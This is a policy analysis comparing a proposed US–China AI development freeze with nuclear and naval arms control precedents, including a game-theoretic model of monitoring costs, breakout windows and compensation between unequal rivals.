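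In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares China's position today with the Soviet Union's between 1945 and 1949. He notes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but he is more hopeful about China. He argues that it needs to talk now because being behind leaves it exposed to an American attack. Stalin was exposed too, though, and he responded by building faster. Ferguson also worries that China might try to take control of Taiwan's chip supply instead of negotiating.

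### Test bans, fissile material and warheads

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. France had tested its first bomb only three years earlier and still needed to develop a hydrogen bomb. President Kennedy hinted at technical help if France joined, but President de Gaulle was not interested. China denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb fourteen months later.

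China and France changed their minds about test bans once they had the weapon designs they needed. In 1996, each finished a last series of tests and then signed a ban on all nuclear tests. China had carried out only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, but it had designs that worked.

India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It had tested only one device, in 1974, and a ban would have left it without a proven arsenal. The permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also just confirmed its exclusion from the recognised nuclear powers. India asked those powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, but they refused. In May 1998 it tested five devices, and Pakistan followed with its own tests within weeks.

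Pakistan's refusal looks more like the dispute over compute. Since 2009 it has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs need. Pakistan's diplomats say that India has more fissile material, and that a cut-off covering only new production would make India's lead permanent. They want a treaty to cover existing stocks as well. India can now also buy foreign uranium for its power stations, which frees more of its own for weapons. China could make the same complaint about a limit on new AI chips that left existing ones alone.

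The closest precedent involves China itself. From 2019 the first Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. China refused, saying that the other two had far larger arsenals. At the time the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads, while the United States had more than 3,700. In July 2020 Fu Cong, a senior Chinese arms control official, said that China would gladly take part if the Americans came down to its level, though he knew they would not.

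China's nuclear arsenal was also about to grow. The National Interest cites a count of about 300 new missile silos under construction, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China's leaders turned down talks about limits while they were far behind, expected to narrow the gap and had received no serious offer of compensation. The same leader and many of the same officials would have to decide on an AI freeze.

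### When the United States refused a freeze

In the early 1980s an American protest movement called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated for a freeze in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour the next year. Soviet leaders said they supported a freeze.

President Reagan rejected a freeze. He said the Soviets had built up their forces while the United States held back, so a freeze would reward them and prevent America from modernising. Chinese commentators now use the same argument against American proposals. Reagan's claim that the Soviets were ahead was debatable, because they had more and larger land-based missiles but the United States had better submarines and bombers.

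Five years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The Soviets destroyed more than twice as many as the Americans. Reagan's supporters credit the build-up that a freeze would have stopped. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and was willing to accept terms that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected. A government that wanted to refuse an AI freeze could cite Reagan's success, but it would be relying on its rival having a leader as willing to make concessions as Gorbachev was.

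### Which way the gap was moving

| State and date | Behind in | Expected the gap to | Main offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | Battleships | Widen | No new Pacific bases, smaller rival fleets | Accepted, left after almost 15 years |
| United States, 1972 | Missile launchers | Widen | Freedom to add warheads | Accepted for five years |
| Non-nuclear states, from 1968 | Nuclear weapons | Stay, in most cases | Civilian technology, promised disarmament | Nearly all accepted, still in force |
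| Soviet Union, 1946 | Atomic bombs | Close | American disarmament later | Refused |
| France and China, 1963 | Weapon designs | Narrow | Perhaps technical help for France | Refused, signed a wider ban in 1996 |
| United States, 1982 | Land-based missiles | Narrow | None beyond the freeze | Refused |
| India, 1996 | Tested weapons | Narrow, if it could test | Very little | Refused |
| Pakistan, since 2009 | Fissile material | Unclear | Very little | Still refusing |
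| China, since 2019 | Warheads | Narrow | Very little | Still refusing |

Whether a state expected the gap to widen or narrow explains these choices much better than the size of the gap. Neither the Soviet Union in 1946 nor Sweden in 1968 had any bombs, yet the Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The most persuasive evidence comes from states that changed their position, because so much else about them stayed the same. The United States accepted a missile freeze in 1972, when it had almost no programmes that a freeze would stop, and rejected a freeze ten years later, when it had several new missiles and a bomber on the way. France and China refused to stop nuclear testing when they needed tests and agreed once they had finished. Japan accepted its naval ratio when its leaders thought they would lose an arms race, and gave notice that it would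 leave the treaty after officers who wanted a race had become dominant.

States also seem more likely to refuse when a crucial threshold is within reach. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 32 months after refusing, China 14 months after and India about 20. But hindsight makes this pattern look more consistent than it was. Sweden was also within reach of a bomb in the 1960s, but it rarely appears on such lists because it never built one. Pakistan and China were already well past the threshold when they refused more recently.

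It is harder to tell how much compensation matters. Every state that accepted got something, but most of those that refused were offered very little, so nobody knows what a generous offer would have achieved. Pakistan doesn't fit any simple rule, because it rejects a cut-off in fissile material production even though, if India can produce the material faster, a cut-off would keep Pakistan from falling further behind. Pakistan has been expanding its own production, so perhaps it expects to do better than outsiders think. It may also object to formal inferiority however it expects to fare, and China could object to an AI freeze for the same reason.

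China's position on AI resembles several of these cases. Its leaders are in something like Kato's position if they look at the next two or three years, when their chip supply will be tightest, but they may feel more like the Chinese government of 1963 if they look to the 2030s. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027. If Beijing follows the precedent of the test bans, it would refuse a freeze before then and find one easier to accept afterwards. But the American frontier keeps moving, so there will usually be some important ability that the Americans have and China expects to have within the year.

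### How far the analogy goes

The table has only nine cases, and historians remember them because they were dramatic. It omits proposals that officials dropped before they became public, as well as agreements too dull to become famous. The expectations in the table are also based partly on what governments said at the time, when they had reasons to exaggerate, and partly on hindsight. The pattern is strong enough to shift a forecast about China somewhat, but too weak to derive a probability from.

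Ships and silos were also easy to count. In 1972 each superpower could check the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. Chips and data centres can be counted to some extent, but satellites can't show what a model can do.

Warships and nuclear weapons also differ in how much relative strength matters. Japan's admirals cared about the difference between 60 and 70 percent because they expected fleets to fight each other. A country with nuclear weapons needs only enough to strike back after an attack, so China kept a few hundred warheads for decades while its rivals had tens of thousands. If AI is more like a nuclear arsenal, a Chinese model somewhat behind the best American one might be enough, and it probably would be for running hospitals and factories. The naval comparison fits hacking better, because one side's model looks for flaws that the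 other side's has missed, and relative ability matters much more.

China has less financial reason to accept a freeze than Japan had to sign the naval treaty. Kato signed mainly because the naval race was ruining Japan financially. Battleships earned no income, so limiting them simply saved money. The data centres that China's internet companies are building cost well under 1 percent of the Chinese economy a year, and the companies hope to profit from them. A freeze would save China some money, but China would give up the income and growth that better models might bring.

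None of these governments thought the weapon itself might escape its builder's control, which is the reason many people support an AI freeze. Fallout is perhaps the nearest parallel. By 1963 nuclear tests had put radioactive material into milk and children's teeth around the world, and public alarm helped produce the partial test ban. The three countries that had already done hundreds of tests agreed to move them underground. France kept testing in the open air until 1974 and China until 1980, and China's tests exposed its own people to fallout. The Soviet biological weapons programme also continued after an accident that killed Soviet citizens. But those dangers were small compared with the loss of a country, and no trailing state has yet had to choose between falling behind and a risk of that size.

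## Whether an agreement between unequal rivals can be kept

A government will sign a freeze if it prefers one to a race, but it will keep the freeze only if it also prefers complying to cheating. That depends on how soon its rival would notice the cheating and how the rival could respond. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Inequality between rivals affects the decision to sign differently from the decision to comply, and some concessions that would persuade a trailing state to sign would make the agreement harder to keep.

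### What inspectors learn

States could remove much of the fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to help its rival defeat it in a war or an arms race. An agreement needs monitoring that reassures one side without exposing the other too much, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

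In the model, a deal is impossible because the inspections needed to detect cheating also give away useful information. If inspection gave away nothing useful, the two states could always find an agreement they both preferred to racing, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the victim could respond. They could then monitor each other perfectly and detect cheating at once, so the victim would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime.

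Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of an agency that hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Thorough inspections would have shown that Iraq was complying, but they would also have shown the United States how to get past his guards. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

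A state may also want to hide how weak it is. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies could see battleships under construction.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile numbers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972 satellites could count launchers without inspectors on the ground, so the superpowers limited launchers instead of missiles.

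### Few sites against many

Washington can already find China's largest data centres by satellite. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's campus at Horinger has about eight times that. But inspectors would learn how many chips each site holds, what kind they are and how well they work. They would also see smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's compute by Epoch's estimate and might lead American investigators to the dealers. Beijing has reason to worry about an accurate count, because Washington could use it to judge how quickly China could race again if the freeze collapsed.

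The five largest known AI data centres are all American, and Epoch AI estimates that the smallest has 769,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times Horinger's capacity. The United States also has many more large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of these are Chinese, though the low count partly reflects what outsiders can verify.

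A country with few large sites risks more of its capacity at each inspection. If the follower had five main data centres and the leader fifty, a weakness that inspectors found at one site would endanger a fifth of the follower's capacity but only a fiftieth of the leader's. The leader, however, has more knowledge to protect. Its data centres hold the better models and training methods, and a Chinese inspector who learned how they worked would be a new route for that knowledge to reach China.

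The CIA drew a similar distinction in 1951. It thought that the United States would learn relatively more from mutual inspections because Soviet society was so closed, but that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research, where it knew less. Inspections probably put the follower in more military danger, while the leader gives away more technical knowledge. Either problem could be enough to prevent a deal. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm, and find that no agreement survives if the trade-off is too severe for even one of them.

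The follower also has more sites to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that visits to data centres are possible now, but they take many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The leader has fewer known sites to visit but worries more about unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a particular company and could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole.

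Negotiators have reduced the trade-off between verification and secrecy before. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. At a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a similar permitted one, inspectors could use a sensor to identify which type was leaving without learning the permitted missile's design.

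For AI, inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of its declared work, without seeing everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters. That would currently suit China, because a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover all five American giants and exempt Horinger. Washington would presumably want a lower threshold, which would mean more intrusive inspections.

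### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan asks how much monitoring an agreement needs and whether both countries would pay for it. In the model, each country either pauses or secretly advances.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The payoffs for mutual cooperation (2.5) and a race (1.0) are calculated from the numbers used in the acceptance inequality, assuming each country expects half of all control. The other two payoffs apply when only one country advances, and they assume a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that breaks out successfully gets full control, for a payoff of 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The country that waits gets only survival, for a payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever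 the other does.

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of exposing a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The victim then resumes development, and both countries end up in a race worth 1.0. Obeying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which rearranges to

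m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m* in Gan's example. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The two limits are compatible only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

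With a 12-month window, the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout has only a 32 percent chance of exposing one in time. A cheater would succeed 68 percent of the time, but the risk of ending up in a race makes cheating no better than complying. This may not reassure a defence ministry, since even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would miss about half of all breakouts. Cutting that share to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

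Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. One can include those secrets by raising the monitoring cost for the country that fears exposure. With a 12-month window, the agreement fails from the start if that cost exceeds 47. China would therefore refuse if it valued the exposed secrets at about three quarters of the cost of the monitoring itself.

### A window that closes

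The follower's window is the time it would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped, minus any time the leader needs to restart. The window shrinks during the freeze as the follower adds chips.

| Month of the freeze | Response window, months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
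| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0. Cooperation is still worth more than that at month 18, but less at month 24. The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries could still deter a breakout, but doing so would leave them worse off than racing.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on assumptions. Cooperation would last at least until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but would never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Negotiators could extend it by requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research during the freeze and checking that they did. Gan estimates that this would make cooperation safe enough to last until month 25.5.

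The window shrinks only as the follower's research capacity grows, so a cap on chips would keep it from shrinking. This is another argument for stopping the growth of chips first, as Forethought prefers.

### Whether the victim would respond

All of this assumes that a country that discovers a breakout will resume development. In the example it would, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. More generally, restarting is worthwhile if

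(1 − p₂) × rZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

where p₁ is the risk of catastrophe when one country advances. The left side is the control that the victim recovers by racing, and the right side is the extra cost and danger of a race. With Gan's numbers, 1.2 is greater than 0.8.

The condition can fail when the follower is weak. If the follower expected a race to give it less than a third of all control, it would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The leader could then cheat without fearing a response, and no amount of monitoring would help.

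Great danger can have the same effect, because a government that signs an agreement out of fear of a race may be too afraid of one to enforce it. The example puts the risk from a race at 40 percent, but Gan's fuller simulation of AI development puts it at 80 percent. At that level, the leader would not respond to a breakout at the start of a freeze, because a race would be too dangerous. Safety research eventually makes a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to be credible, and cooperation lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately unless monitoring gets cheaper.

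Politics could also delay a response. NIPP (2026), the think tank behind Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control, says Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This claim has some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

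Such delays would be disastrous with a seven-month window. In Gan's example, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. Governments could save time by agreeing in advance what counts as a violation and what the consequences will be.

### More equal compute, less time

The follower in Gan's main example does little research of its own and gets most of its progress from diffusion, which fades as the follower catches up. The table uses the same six-month lag but a follower with more research capacity and less diffusion.

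| Follower's research capacity, relative to the leader's | Window at the start, months | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 6.0 | Never starts |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | Never starts |

With equal compute, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement could start at the usual cost. Halving the cost would shorten the critical window to 3.45 months, which would allow an agreement to start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

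In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute, roughly China's position, would have about 38 percent of the leader's research capacity. Interpolating between the rows of the table suggests that cooperation would then last only about four months, compared with nineteen in the main example. China may get less out of its chips than this implies, because they are spread among many companies and some are hard to use for training. The main example seems to overestimate how much time Washington would have.

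A common ceiling would make this problem worse. Once the follower had caught up, any secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead, and the other side would have time to respond only if a small lead were not decisive. If a cheater needed a year's worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, cooperation between equals could last until month 12.4, but if six months' worth were enough, cooperation could not start. The ceiling that makes Beijing more willing to sign would therefore leave both governments more exposed to cheating.

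### Unequal stakes, less reason to obey

So far, we have assumed that each country expects to get half of all control from a race. A leader with more chips and better models would probably expect more than half, which changes the follower's incentives.

| Leader's expected share of control in a race | Critical window, months | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.39 | Month 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
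| 55% | 8.94 | Month 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.15 | Month 2.9 |

Gan gives each country the same share of control under an agreement as in a race, so if the leader expects a 60 percent share, the follower's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.14 under cooperation and from 1.0 to 0.76 in a race. The follower then gains 1.38 from cooperating instead of 1.5, so it will pay for less monitoring. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2 to the follower, so deterring it requires a 43 percent chance of exposing it in time, up from 32 percent. If the leader expects more than about 62 percent, the agreement cannot start.

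A clear lead in compute thus gives the leader more time to respond but the follower less reason to obey. Gan's model does not link the two effects, so it does not show which is stronger, but the tables allow a rough comparison. Suppose the follower's research capacity doubles from 0.13 to 0.27 of the leader's, which makes both countries expect half of all control. Cooperation would then last until month 8.0, which is longer than before if the leader had expected 60 percent (month 2.9) but shorter if it had expected 55 percent (month 10.8).

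Cooperation also depends on how long the follower has to discover and answer a breakout by the leader. Gan assumes this is 12 months, however many chips the leader adds. If the leader's growing compute shortens that time as well, and a year's worth of progress is decisive, cooperation in the main example ends at month 12.4. In that case the leader is the more dangerous cheater, as Beijing would expect.

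Another assumption works in the opposite direction. The model counts the follower's breakout as a success as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 to the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to cripple the leader's computers. If all that matters is who first surpasses human scientists, the leader has much less to fear from a follower that cheats.

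### Paying the follower to comply

The leader could give the follower more reason to comply by promising it a payment at the end of the freeze if neither side has broken it. If the leader expects 60 percent of control from a race, a payment worth 0.36 would raise the follower's value from cooperating back to 2.5. The leader would have less left to spend on monitoring, but under Gan's conditions cooperation would still last until about month 17 instead of month 2.9.

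If the leader paid the follower in chips at the start and they doubled the follower's research speed, the window would begin at about nine months or less, and cooperation would end by about month 7. Money, tariff cuts or a say in how the freeze ends would not speed up a breakout in the same way. The payment should also come late, because a country that was secretly cheating would still collect any earlier instalments.

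A trailing state may not trust a stronger rival's promise to compensate it later. Aarne and Petrie expect the trailing state to use its remaining leverage to demand early guarantees about the balance of power, such as shared access to leading models or a veto over new kinds of training. They think the leader would much rather keep its technological advantage and promise not to threaten other countries' sovereignty. A veto seems more useful than shared access for keeping a freeze, since it would give the trailing state some control over the leader's next step without speeding up the trailing state's own development.
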